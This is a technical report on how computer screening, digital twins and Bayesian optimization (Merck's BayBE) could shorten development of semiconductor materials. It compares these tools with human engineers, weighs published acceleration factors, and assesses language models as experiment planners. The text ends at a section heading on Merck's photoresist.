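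The last test simulates the reaction with the surface and takes the most computation. Schrödinger used DFT to calculate how readily each palladium complex would react to deposit the metal. A fuller calculation includes a model of the wafer. Kim and colleagues used one in the inhibitor study, where they also tested four precursors. They placed each precursor at eight hydroxyl groups (each an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) and five oxygen bridges on the silicon oxide, in several orientations. At the hydroxyl groups, all four reacted with barriers below 1 eV and released energy, so all four would pass the screen. At the bridges, the barriers were usually higher.

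Schrödinger does not report any laboratory test of the palladium candidates that passed its screen, so the example shows how a screen works but not how often it is right. The tungsten study tests the logic better, at least for the stability test. When Currie and colleagues heated a few milligrams of each compound on a sensitive balance, one left 49% of its mass behind, which showed that much of it had decomposed instead of evaporating. They tried it in a deposition chamber anyway, under twelve sets of conditions, and never got reliable film growth.

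### Three kinds of digital twin

The screen above uses computer models of molecules and surfaces, which some people would call digital twins. Others use the term for models of machines or factories. The difference matters for Merck's claim because each kind of twin saves time at a different stage.

A digital twin of a material is an atomic simulation that researchers update to match measurements of the real substance. It helps a chemist decide whether a molecule is worth making.

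A twin of a process predicts what a machine will do with a material that already exists. In atomic layer deposition, a very simple one might describe how the precursor fills the free sites on the surface:

θ = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

Here θ is the share of sites filled after a pulse of length t, and τ is a time that depends on the precursor, the pressure and the temperature. Suppose an engineer starts with τ = 0.5 seconds. The model predicts that a one-second pulse fills 86% of the sites and that filling 98% takes 2.0 seconds. But a test wafer shows only 80% filled after one second. The engineer raises τ to 0.62 seconds, and the predicted pulse for 98% becomes 2.4 seconds. A few corrections like this could replace a long series of test wafers. A realistic twin would also need to include the shape of the wafer's surface, because the exposure needed to coat a deep hole grows roughly with the square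 of the hole's depth-to-width ratio.

The equivalent for a slurry or photoresist is a model of mixing, which predicts a liquid's properties from its recipe. Merck has something close to this. *Reliable Digital Twins in Manufacturing for Robust and Uncertainty-Aware Prediction*, the abstract of a SEMICON Korea talk by Steven Eulig and Gianni Klesse of Merck, mentions models that forecast important quality measures from "virtual formulations", which are recipes that exist only on a computer. Merck uses these models to run production, but the same kind of model could help a chemist choose which mixtures to try.

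Most of what Merck has published about digital twins concerns twins of production lines, which model plants that are already making a product. Because raw materials vary between deliveries, Merck's models forecast the quality of a batch before production starts so that staff can adjust the process. According to the SEMICON Korea abstract, Merck has eliminated scrap, reduced quality-control measurements and increased throughput this way, but the abstract gives no figures. CHEManager (2025) reports that Merck's plant in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, also uses digital twins for purposes that include predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

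The digital twin in the July claim is most likely a twin of a process. A production-line twin would come too late for early development, and Merck's Taiwan abstract uses a separate name for its atomic simulations. SEMI's *Digital Solutions* (2023), a notice for a webinar that Merck sponsored, also fits this reading. It describes digital twins as part of a combination of engineering principles and data analytics, which suggests a model of a machine more than a model of a molecule.

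This is an inference, and production data could still play a part. Merck KGaA says it passes lessons from high-volume manufacturing back to research to speed up new materials. For example, engineers at a plant may discover that a trace of some metal ruins a film, and chemists can then avoid that metal in the next precursor. Merck has not disclosed what the twin in the July claim represents, how many candidates or test wafers it has made unnecessary, or how closely its predictions match measured results. Without these facts, outsiders cannot work out how many of the saved months are due to the twin.

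### How screening fails, and how to notice

Learned potentials are least reliable for chemistry missing from their training data, which is a serious weakness in a search for new materials. The general-purpose potential in the deposition study described solid silicon oxide very well, but Kim and colleagues found that its energy for a single oxygen atom was off by 0.26 eV and that it gave the wrong shape for the molecule SiH₂O. These were the two particles the simulation would fire at the surface. The team found the errors by recalculating examples with DFT and fixed them by retraining the potential. Anyone who uses a learned potential can make the same check on a random sample of snapshots.

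A DFT calculation gives a precise answer even if the surface modelled is the wrong one, so it cannot reveal that mistake. Many earlier calculations used perfect crystals, while the films on real wafers are often disordered. *A Computational Study for Screening High-Selectivity Inhibitors in Area-Selective Atomic Layer Deposition* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculated barrier of 1.78 eV for pivalic acid on crystalline silicon oxide. With that barrier, a molecule would take about five years to react at 150 °C. In experiments, the acid attached readily, so a screen based on the crystal would have rejected a molecule that works.

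Impurities cause similar errors. Silicon nitride picks up oxygen in a chip factory, so Kim and colleagues replaced one in eleven nitrogen atoms in their model with oxygen. They also calculated that one of their two inhibitors would react with traces of moisture in the deposition chamber before it reached the wafer, so they simulated the product of that reaction instead of the original inhibitor.

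Another approach is to train a model directly on experimental results, which include the effects of real surfaces. In *Experimentally Grounded Machine Learning of Precursor-Surface-Reactant Chemistry in Atomic Layer Deposition*, Gu, Le and colleagues (2026) collected 560 published results covering 76 precursors. Their model predicts whether a precursor sticks to a surface and whether a film then grows. Its balanced accuracy was 79% for sticking and 85% for growth. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on positive and negative cases, so guessing scores 50%.

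The model did worse in a stricter test, in which Gu and colleagues removed one precursor at a time, retrained the model on the rest and used it to predict how the missing one would behave. For precursors with both positive and negative results, the average score for sticking was only 66%, and it varied widely between precursors. In the team's own laboratory, the model was right about 10 of 14 new combinations of precursor and surface. All four misses had predicted probabilities between 37% and 62%, so a careful chemist would have treated them as undecided. But in another test, a cobalt compound stuck to silicon oxide although the model had given it only an 11% chance of doing so.

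Part of the problem is that the model has no inputs for precursor dose, purge length or the exact groups of atoms on the surface. It includes temperature, but removing it hardly changed the scores. This suggests that the model has learned little about temperature, even though a difference of a few dozen degrees can determine whether a film grows.

Even so, a model like this could save a lot of work. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates would stick to the surface. With the error rates that Gu and colleagues found in their main test, the model would pass 17 of those 20 and 21 of the 80 that would not stick. Chemists would make 38 molecules instead of 100 and miss three good ones. They could measure that loss only by also making a few of the rejected molecules.

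Simulations also cover too little time. In the deposition study, a new particle hit the surface every 20 picoseconds, far more often than in a real chamber, so slow changes, such as the film becoming denser, had no time to happen. Kim and colleagues partly made up for this by heating the simulated film to 1,700 kelvins after each stage. In one of the etching simulations by An and colleagues, the ions removed more than 10 nanometers of silicon oxide before a protective carbon film formed. This was much more than in the matching experiment, and only the comparison with measured data revealed the error.

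A digital twin can also start out accurate and become wrong later. Suppliers change, equipment wears out and engineers adjust the process, while the model still reflects the old conditions. According to the SEMICON Korea abstract, prediction errors grow after a year, and models without prediction intervals then often miss unusual batches. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the measured value for about 95 batches in 100. If 15 fall outside it, that is a clear sign that the twin no longer matches the plant. This check requires staff to measure the batches. Merck presents fewer quality measurements as a benefit of its twins, but each measurement it drops makes it harder to detect that a twin has become inaccurate.

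## Choosing the next experiment with Bayesian optimization

Screening narrows the list of candidates, but a team usually still has far more possible experiments than it can run. Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next few.

BayBE, probably the "BaBE" in the July claim, is by far the best documented of Merck's tools. Fitzner, Šošić and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *BayBE* and report four tests of it. All the researchers worked for Merck or a subsidiary at the time, but they published the data and scripts, so outsiders can repeat the tests.

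### From internal projects to public software

BayBE began when Merck merged two projects on Bayesian optimization, according to *Accelerating Discovery*, an award notice from Digital Discovery, the journal that published the paper. Merck released the program in December 2023 with the Acceleration Consortium, a University of Toronto group that works on self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. The license lets anyone use BayBE, including Merck's competitors.

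All three of Merck KGaA's businesses, including electronics, helped build BayBE, but none of the three uses the company named at the release concerns chip materials. One selects additives that make liquids less viscous, one is a planner for all of Merck's laboratory staff, and one runs an automated reactor in the life science business. In the Acceleration Consortium's *Collaboration update* (2024), Merck's Philipp Harbach says BayBE has made a difference in drug-like molecules, organic chemistry, formulations and polymers. Photoresists and slurries are formulations, so his list has some relevance to chipmaking, but it does not include thin films. The consortium's polymer and formulation laboratories were testing BayBE against other planners at the time, but the update gives no results.

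Merck has since added interfaces that let other programs, including AI agents, call BayBE. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a system in which agents manage a laboratory and BayBE is one of the programs that can choose the experiments. Elvis could use BayBE in the same way, but no public source describes a link between them.

### Fitting the model

A search with BayBE is called a campaign. It repeats four steps:

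1. Fit a surrogate model, which predicts the result of each possible experiment and the uncertainty of that prediction.
2. Score each possible experiment with an acquisition function, a formula for how worthwhile it would be, and choose the one with the highest score.
3. Run the experiment.
4. Add the result to the data and return to the first step.

The example on BayBE's GitHub page has three grain sizes, three pressures and four solvents, which makes 36 combinations. The program has no data at first, so it picks three experiments that are far apart. They produce yields of 79.8%, 54.1% and 59.4%, and from then on the program uses its model to choose the next experiments.

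The model in the published tests is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over all the curves that could link settings to results. For any finite set of settings, the results follow a joint normal distribution. Two functions define the process completely. The mean function μ(x) is the result to expect at setting x before anyone has measured anything. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the results at two settings, or how closely they rise and fall together. A common choice is

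k(x, x′) = v² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²)

where v is the typical spread of the results and l, the length scale, is the distance over which results stay similar.

Suppose a team scores its films from 0 to 100 and expects a score of 60, with v = 10 and l = 20 °C. The first film, grown at 250 °C, scores 80. After one exact measurement y at x₁, the prediction m and its uncertainty s at any other temperature x are

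m = μ + r(y − μ)

s = v√(1 − r²)

where r = k(x, x₁)/v². At 260 °C, r is 0.88, so the model predicts about 78 with an uncertainty of about 5. At 310 °C, r is only 0.01, and the measurement has almost no influence. The prediction there returns to 60 and the uncertainty to 10.

With many measurements, the same calculation needs matrices:

m(x) = μ + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

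Here y is the list of results, K contains the kernel values for all pairs of tested settings, and k contains those between the new setting and each tested one. I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

The software normally adjusts v, l and σ to fit the data. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) points out that this is hard to do well with only a few experiments, and that the uncertainty can come out too large or too small. The units matter too. If one setting is a pressure of several hundred thousand pascals and another is a gas fraction between 0.1 and 0.2, the pressure will dominate every distance unless the team first rescales both.

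### Scoring the candidates

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, which Fitzner and colleagues also use. An experiment's improvement is the amount by which its result beats the best one so far, or zero if it does not. Averaging this over the model's normal distribution gives

EI = (m − b)F(z) + s f(z), with z = (m − b)/s

where b is the best result so far, F is the cumulative normal distribution and f is the normal density. The first term rewards a high prediction and the second rewards uncertainty. Take a best result of 80 and two candidates:

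| Candidate | Prediction m | Uncertainty s | z | Chance of beating 80 | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 2 | 98% | 2.01 |
| B | 78 | 8 | −0.25 | 40% | 2.29 |

A is almost certain to be a little better than the best film. B will probably be worse than that film, but when it is better, it is better by 5.7 points on average. B therefore has the higher score, and the team tests it first. If B turns out badly, little is lost, because the team can still test A next. If B scores 90, the team no longer needs A.

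If B's uncertainty were 7 instead of 8, its score would fall to 1.91 and A would go first, so a poor estimate of the uncertainty can change the order of the experiments.

A low mean function can also trap a search near its first good result, because predictions far from the data return to that mean and make unexplored settings look unattractive. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a remedy in which the software draws a new mean before each experiment, at random between the lowest and highest results so far. A team using it grew high-quality films of strontium titanate, a crystalline oxide, after 44 growth runs. The review does not report how many runs the team would have needed without the remedy, though strontium titanate is more relevant to chipmakers than most examples in this field.

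### Setting up a search

Before the first experiment, the user tells BayBE which settings can vary and which combinations to rule out. According to the *Constraints* page of BayBE's user guide, the program can keep the fractions of a mixture adding up to 1, limit the number of ingredients, or exclude certain solvents above 150 degrees. A deposition team could exclude every temperature at which its precursor decomposes. Constraints can also remove duplicates, since a mixture of three different solvents can be listed in six orders but needs to be tested only once.

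The user must also define success, which is harder when a film has to meet several targets. BayBE's *Objective* describes two ways to do it. In the first, the user scales each target, usually to between 0 and 1, and combines the scaled values t into a single score with weights w. The score is either a weighted average or a weighted geometric mean:

D = (t₁^w₁ × t₂^w₂ × …)^(1/(w₁ + w₂ + …))

The difference matters for chip materials because a film that fails to cover the bottom of a hole is useless, however well it conducts. If one film scores 0.9 for resistivity and 0.1 for step coverage, and another scores 0.5 for both, their averages with equal weights are both 0.5. Their geometric means are 0.3 and 0.5, which is more sensible because the film with poor coverage ranks lower.

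The second way is to look for the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on every target. The team chooses among them after the experiments. This suits a project whose specification is still under negotiation, because the laboratory does not have to fix the weights before the customer settles on them.

Most laboratories run several samples at once. When searching over a list of settings, BayBE picks each batch one point at a time, taking account of the points already in it, because the highest-scoring settings may be almost identical. Batches reduce the number of rounds, but BayBE chooses the later samples in each batch without results from the earlier ones. The team can also continue with incomplete results. If a film's thickness is ready on Monday and its carbon content on Friday, they can enter the thickness and ask for the next experiment on Monday.

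### Describing chemicals in numbers

A Gaussian process requires distances between settings. The distance between two temperatures is obvious, but the distance between two solvents or precursors is not, so the software must first turn each substance into numbers. The method of doing this, called an encoding, has a large effect on the search.

Numbering methanol, hexane and ethanol 1, 2 and 3 puts methanol closer to hexane than to ethanol, although it is chemically more like ethanol. One-hot encoding gives each substance its own column, so the three become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair is then equally far apart, so a good result with methanol doesn't make ethanol look more promising than hexane. A chemical encoding uses measured or calculated properties. With molar mass and dielectric constant, a measure of polarity, methanol is (32, 33), ethanol (46, 25) and hexane (86, 2),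 which puts methanol about 16 units from ethanol and 62 from hexane.

BayBE offers about three dozen chemical encodings. One of the most detailed, Mordred, calculates about 1,800 properties from a molecule's structure. Many of these carry nearly the same information, so BayBE goes through them in order and drops any that correlate too strongly with those already chosen. In the published tests, it kept only properties whose correlation was below 0.7.

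Fitzner and colleagues tested the encodings on a direct arylation, a reaction that attaches an aromatic ring to another molecule. Shields and colleagues had already run it under all 1,728 combinations of three temperatures, three concentrations and 192 sets of solvent, base and ligand, so a search could be replayed on a computer. BayBE chose an experiment, looked up the recorded yield and chose the next one. Over 100 replays with different random starting points, the average best yield reached 90% after 16 experiments with Mordred and 37 with one-hot encoding, so Mordred needed 57% fewer experiments.

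The team's second test used California house prices to search for the area with the highest median house value, with ZIP code as the only setting. Treating ZIP codes as numbers or one-hot categories worked no better than random choice. When the team replaced each code with its latitude and longitude, the search reached a value of 4.5, on a scale with a maximum of 5, in fewer steps. Across 200 replays, it took an average of 12 steps instead of 23, a 48% reduction.

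The test on house prices shows the value of custom encodings, in which the user supplies the numbers. Chip materials may well need them. The built-in encodings are meant for small molecules, and many standard chemical properties were designed for organic compounds, whereas a precursor often has a metal atom at its center. A team could instead supply the bond energies and vapor pressures from its screening calculations. For the abrasive in a polishing slurry, it could use the particles' size and hardness.

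### Reusing earlier experiments

An ordinary campaign starts without data, even if the company ran a very similar one last year. Transfer learning lets the new campaign use the old results. This could be BayBE's most valuable feature for Merck, which is digitizing 1.7 million past experiments in its electronics business. Fitzner and colleagues mention a case from the semiconductor industry in which a factory has to buy a material from a new vendor, and the supposedly equivalent product behaves a little differently.

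If the team knows what changed and has measured it, it can add that as an ordinary setting. Often it does not know. BayBE then multiplies the usual kernel by a second one for the two campaigns, or tasks, t and t′:

k_total = k(x, x′) × k_task(t, t′)

The second kernel reduces all the differences between two campaigns to a single correlation, which the software estimates from the data. In the earlier example, a film grown at 250 °C scored 80 when the expected score was 60. Suppose that film came from an old chamber and the team now wants a prediction for a new chamber at the same temperature. If the correlation between the chambers is 0.9, the prediction is 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 78. If it is zero, the prediction stays at 60.

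For their third test, Fitzner and colleagues divided the arylation data by temperature and treated 90, 105 and 120 °C as if they were three laboratories. They searched for a high yield at 105 °C, using varying amounts of data from the other two temperatures. Yields at 90 and 120 °C had correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 with those at 105 °C. Over 100 replays, the data from the other temperatures clearly sped up the search, especially in the first few experiments, and even a small amount helped. A model that included the actual temperature did slightly better than one that had to estimate how the three datasets were related. The paper has no single figure for the number of experiments saved. The team also repeated the test with each of the other temperatures and each of the three concentrations as the target.

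These were favorable conditions, with closely related tasks and up to 1,152 old results. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues, 2026) studied the same family of models with much less data and found serious errors. One experiment at Meta used artificial functions, with eight measurements per task and a true correlation of 0.8 between the new task and each of two old ones. On each of the two functions tested, the model estimated a negative correlation for at least one old task in seven of ten runs. In the chamber example, a correlation of −0.9 would turn the prediction of 78 into 42, and the search would avoid the temperature that had worked.

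When all eight new measurements repeated settings from the old tasks, the sign was wrong in only one run out of ten on one function and three out of ten on the other. But repeating old settings leaves fewer experiments for new ones, so the searches did not consistently get faster. Hvarfner and colleagues also recommend forbidding negative correlations, arguing that nobody would deliberately add data from an opposite task. That would rule out the demonstration in BayBE's *Transfer Learning*, where data from an upside-down copy of the function speeds up the search.

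Old data can therefore slow a search, which specialists call negative transfer. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list a different precursor source and the history of the deposition chamber among the possible causes, and both are routine concerns in this industry. BayBE's guide advises users to check that old and new results are correlated before combining them. It is also worth running a second model without the old data to see whether they help.

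### Deciding when to stop

A campaign can waste weeks on small or nonexistent gains. Researchers can use the expected improvement scores to decide when to stop, because the scores shrink when little remains to be found. In their fourth test, Fitzner and colleagues reused the arylation data but removed all results above 80%, so that the best available yield was not an obvious limit like 100%. They ended a campaign once fewer than half of the remaining candidates had an expected improvement of at least 0.5 percentage points of yield.

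All five campaigns that the rule stopped had already reached 80%, while the average curve for uninterrupted campaigns came from 20 replays. Five campaigns are encouraging but weak evidence, since a rule that stops 20% of campaigns too early would still make no mistakes in five campaigns about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). BayBE supplies automatic stopping as an example for users to adapt, and each team has to choose its own threshold because 0.5 points would make little sense for a film's resistivity.

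### Badly drawn search spaces and noisy measurements

In an ordinary campaign, the user fixes the search space at the start. If a team allows temperatures from 200 to 300 °C and the best film forms at 320 °C, BayBE will never suggest that temperature. Best results clustered at the edge of the allowed range are a common sign of this mistake. A stopping rule also helps, because it ends a futile campaign sooner and prompts the team to reconsider the range.

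A very large search space can also exclude the best combination. Six settings with ten values each make a million combinations, and software may have to discard some of them. The system in *La Agente Óptima* does this when the number of combinations exceeds a limit the user can set. If it kept 5% of them, the best one would have about a 95% chance of being left out.

BayBE's guide says that certain surrogate models cannot handle constraints on continuous settings and that the program then ignores those constraints without warning. A chemist might notice if the suggested ingredients added up to 130%, but a forbidden combination of gas flows would be easier to miss. The program may also suggest an experiment similar to one that has already failed. This can happen when a wafer comes out with no measurable film and the team records nothing, because the model's uncertainty in that region stays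 high.

Two wafers from the same recipe never come out exactly alike, and a Gaussian process can allow for this noise. In the one-film example, with 5 points of noise, the model would predict 76 at 250 °C instead of the measured 80, since part of the high score was probably luck. But this works only if the noise estimate is about right, and there are few repeated measurements to base it on.

The best score so far is especially likely to have been inflated by noise. If ten films all have a true quality of 75 and the measurement noise is 3 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 79.6 on average. A new candidate with a prediction of 77 and an uncertainty of 2 has an expected improvement of 2.17 over the true value of 75, but only 0.09 over the inflated 79.6. The team would probably pass over a better film, and a stopping rule like the one above could end the campaign too early. Some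 newer acquisition functions reduce this problem by using the model's estimates for the tested films instead of the raw scores. Repeating the best experiment also helps, though it uses another wafer. *Bayesian Optimization for Intrinsically Noisy Response Surfaces* (van Beek, 2025) notes that physical experiments combine noise with tight budgets, and that the effect of the usual simplifying assumptions under these conditions is not fully understood.

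### Where "at least 50%" comes from

Fitzner and colleagues write in their abstract that BayBE's features can reduce the average number of experiments "by at least 50%", and cost and time by the same factor. Only the two encoding tests produced a figure for savings, and the figure from the house-price test is slightly under 50%. The transfer and stopping tests showed unquantified benefits.

More importantly, the comparison is with default settings for the same kind of optimizer, such as one-hot encoding. One-hot encoding is a weak baseline because it did about as badly as random choice in both tests. Chemists don't choose solvents at random, and none of the four tests compared BayBE with a chemist's choices. The tests therefore don't show whether a laboratory that switched from its chemists' judgment to BayBE would save more than half of its experiments or far fewer.

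The replays also left out problems that slow real searches. Every result was already on file, so no experiment failed, a good result was certain to exist within the search space, and looking up the same conditions twice gave the same number. The data came from an organic reaction and the housing market, not from films, resists or slurries. BayBE includes software for running such replays, so Merck could run them on its own deposition records, starting from the settings its engineers chose. Merck does not appear to have published a test of this kind.

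## How many experiments such methods save in tests

None of Merck's published tests of BayBE compared the program with a chemist. Lam Research, a US company that makes equipment for chip factories, has compared algorithms with its own engineers. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. The algorithms are several years old, but this is the closest published test of a claim like Merck's. It concerns a chip process, starts with almost no data and measures the cost of meeting a specification.

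### Engineers against algorithms

The players had to etch a deep, narrow hole into silicon oxide. Each recipe they tried consisted of 11 settings, including pressure, plasma power, gas flows and temperature. A simulator calibrated on real data returned a picture of the hole and six measurements. A recipe succeeded only if all six were within their limits, and a random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success. To imitate a laboratory budget, Kanarik and colleagues charged $1,000 for each recipe plus $1,000 for each batch.

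Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three of them with more than seven years of experience. The best engineer met the target for $105,000. That pays for 84 recipes in 21 batches, at the engineers' average of four recipes per batch.

Three Bayesian optimization programs then tried the same task without prior training. Each began with 32 scattered recipes, then chose one recipe at a time. The team ran each program 100 times and stopped any run whose cost reached the expert's $105,000. Only 13 of the 300 runs met the target for less. The team let one run continue, and it needed $739,000, or 385 recipes. In an interview for Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, Keren Kanarik said that at the beginning of development the programs "just got lost".

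Scoring by cost made the programs look somewhat worse than they were. After the first 32 recipes, they ran one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while the engineers paid about $1,250 per recipe. The long run cost seven times as much as the expert's but used 4.6 times as many recipes, so it still did far worse when measured by recipe count.

The programs did far better when the expert supplied the early results and narrowed the range of each setting before a program took over. With the best program, which used a Gaussian process, and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024), from Lam, reports that 99% of these runs beat the expert. The timing of the handover mattered a lot. With the earliest handover, no program beat the expert in more than 43% of its runs, and by the time of a late one, the team had already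 paid for the expert's slow final adjustments. The narrower ranges alone raised a random recipe's chance of success ninetyfold, to 0.27%.

In the closest test, the hybrid of expert and program therefore cost about half as much as the best of six engineers. It could save much less time. If the expert spends $20,000 (an invented figure) on four batches before the handover, the remaining $32,000 pays for 16 batches of one recipe each, for a total of 20 rounds. The expert alone needed 21. In Gottscho's slides, electron microscopy takes 12 to 120 hours per cycle. When measurement is that slow, the number of rounds largely determines the length of the project, so the hybrid in this example would save hardly any time. A program that proposes several recipes at once, as BayBE can, might do better, but Lam's contest did not test one.

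A later study, *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), reports a much larger gain on the same kind of etch. The team, which includes one researcher from Lam, trained a neural network to work backward from the desired hole to the settings. The network met the limits in five iterations, compared with at least 20 for Lam's hybrid and 84 for the senior engineer.

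The comparison is uneven because the team took the rival figures from the 2023 paper, worked only in simulation and first trained the network on an emulator, a fast imitation of the process. Much of the learning took place before the count began. Lam's own emulator of the etch needed 240,533 simulated recipes, according to Gottscho. A company can afford these at about 11 cents each, but the same number of real experiments at $1,000 each would cost $240 million. The winning recipe also made a hole 2,256 nanometers deep, just above the minimum of 2,250, so ordinary variation between wafers might make some holes too shallow.

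### The acceleration factor

Researchers who build self-driving laboratories usually express the saving as an acceleration factor:

AF = n_ref / n_guided

Here n_ref is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a chosen target, and n_guided is the number the guided method needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments and an optimizer takes 10, the factor is 6.

That is also the typical published value. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies with 63 benchmarks and found acceleration factors from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. This median does not mean "six times faster than before". Of the 33 factors in the review's table, only seven come from studies that ran real experiments for both methods. Another 19 come from replays of old data and seven from computer models. None of the 33 is below 1, although optimizers sometimes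 do worse than the method they are compared with, as they did at Lam. Researchers may be less likely to publish a benchmark in which their new system does worse.

Most of the studies compared their method with choosing experiments at random, which no materials company does. The review's table has only one direct comparison between an optimizer and people, who had to find the best temperature for a synthesis. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimizer needed ten, a factor of 1.3.

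The review also describes a larger comparison with humans but doesn't give a factor. Shields and colleagues asked 50 expert chemists to optimize the arylation reaction that Merck later used to test BayBE. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the optimizer's. By the 15th experiment, the optimizer had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. This partly fills the gap in Merck's tests, at least for organic reactions. It also fits Lam's finding that people are better at the start and algorithms are better near the end.

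A realistic industrial baseline would be the company's own routine. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), a study of cutting wafers into chips, includes such a baseline, in which a process engineer starts from standard settings in a database and refines them by the usual rules. An acceleration factor measured against that engineer would be much more useful to a manager than one measured against randomly chosen experiments.

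### Why the target and the number of variables matter

Even with the same baseline, the factor depends on how good a result has to be. If a share p of all candidates meets the target, random choice has an even chance of finding one after

n = ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

experiments. The table combines this formula with invented numbers for a guided method.

| Candidates that meet the target | Random experiments | Guided experiments (invented) | Factor |
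|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 15 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 20 | 35 |

A harder target slows the guided method, but it slows random choice much more, so the factor rises. The same effect appears in real data. One study in the review compared an optimizer with a grid of 600 designs in a search for tough 3D-printed structures. The factor was 18 when the target was the best result from the grid, and 56 when it was the best result from the optimizer.

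More variables have a similar effect. If a good film requires each setting to be within a certain 30% of its range, then 9% of recipes work with two settings, 0.8% with four and 0.07% with six. Choosing recipes at random would take about 7, 85 and 950 experiments. Adesiji and colleagues found higher factors in problems with more variables, which they call a "blessing of dimensionality". But much of this gain comes from comparing with random choice, which is a weak baseline. An engineer who knows that four of the six settings should stay near their usual values would need fewer than 950 experiments.

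The number of experiments saved can depend even more on the property the team wants to improve than on the number of variables. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) replayed searches on four sets of measurements and counted the experiments needed to find the single best candidate. They averaged the counts over 25 starting points for the guided methods and 1,000 for random choice. The factors below are calculated from these averages.

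| Property to maximize | Candidates | Random choice | Gaussian process | Factor | Language model (Gemma 4 31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr rotation (a magnetic effect on reflected light) | 921 | 462 | 8.4 | 55 | 31 |
| Coercivity (resistance to demagnetization) | 921 | 448 | 92 | 4.9 | 210 |
| Yield strength of steel | 312 | 159 | 43 | 3.7 | 44 |
| Electrostrain (stretching in an electric field) | 81 | 40 | 18 | 2.2 | 14 |

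In the first two rows, the same optimizer searched the same 921 thin-film alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel, described by the same three numbers. Only the property changed, and the factor fell from 55 for Kerr rotation to 4.9 for coercivity. Kerr rotation probably varies smoothly with composition, so a few measurements indicate where the peak is, while coercivity is more irregular. A supplier that accurately reported only the first result would give customers a very misleading idea of what to expect for coercivity.

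### Language models as planners

The last column of the table shows a different kind of planner, a language model that takes the results so far and a list of the remaining candidates and picks the one to test next. It needs no surrogate model or acquisition function, and it may have learned useful chemistry in training. Merck's planned agents could choose experiments this way or use BayBE.

Demir and colleagues tested five open-weight models. When shown the full list, every model beat random choice on every task, but the Gaussian process was faster than all five on three of the four tasks. The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. One model needed 469 experiments on average, slightly more than random choice, when the researchers split the coercivity list into groups of 20 and had it pick winners in successive rounds. In the steel task, another model almost never picked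 anything beyond the first 100 entries, although the list was in random order.

In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues (MacKnight, Regio et al., 2025) compared 18 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with six versions of Bayesian optimization. They tested each method on six datasets of organic reactions, with 20 runs of 20 experiments on each dataset. The best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on the five datasets with a single goal. Their advantage was largest where good reaction conditions were rare. Bayesian optimization did better on the sixth dataset, where the goal was to make more of one product and less of another.

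These reactions suited language models because the choices were between named substances, such as solvents and catalysts, and the chemistry papers used to train such models contain a great deal about them. MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimization for problems with continuous settings, several goals at once or unfamiliar chemistry. Developing a film from a new precursor usually involves all three.

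A planner that relies on what it has read may make little use of new results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this by shuffling the results before showing them to the model. In one task, the model had five rounds of 128 experiments to find genes that affect an immune signal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 59 of the 654 relevant genes with the true results and 58 with the shuffled ones, so the results of more than 500 experiments apparently did almost nothing to improve its choices.

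That model is old, and newer ones can learn from results. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT5 on simulated atomic layer deposition. Without prior information about the process, the models had to find doses of the two gases just long enough for growth per cycle to reach its plateau. The study covered five processes with two starting guesses and ten runs for each combination. Starting from the same guess of 0.2 seconds, the models settled on about 0.9 seconds for a fast precursor and 3.4 to 3.8 seconds for a slow one. Such different results would be unlikely if they ignored the data.

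The models usually needed 15 experiments or fewer, about as many as human experts report in the literature. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes needed nearly ten times as many, though it also adjusted the purges between the doses. In a quarter of the runs, the final recipe fell at least 4 or 5% short of the plateau. The models did worse on processes with a fault that makes the film keep growing for as long as the gas flows. They recognized this fault in only three to six runs out of ten, mainly because they often had not tried a long enough dose. One deliberately long dose, which an experienced chemist might well have thought of, would probably have exposed it.

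A sensible compromise is to use the language model to suggest where to look and a statistical method to choose what to test. In a simple version by Gupta and colleagues, the language model names five starting points and a program fills the batch with similar candidates. This matched or beat the classical methods on their tasks. Newer hybrids divide the work differently. In *STaSBO* (2026), a language model plans the strategy for a Bayesian optimizer, while *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the model's preferences to guide the search. Both resemble Lam's 2023 approach, with a language model replacing the expert.

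### Merck's photoresist

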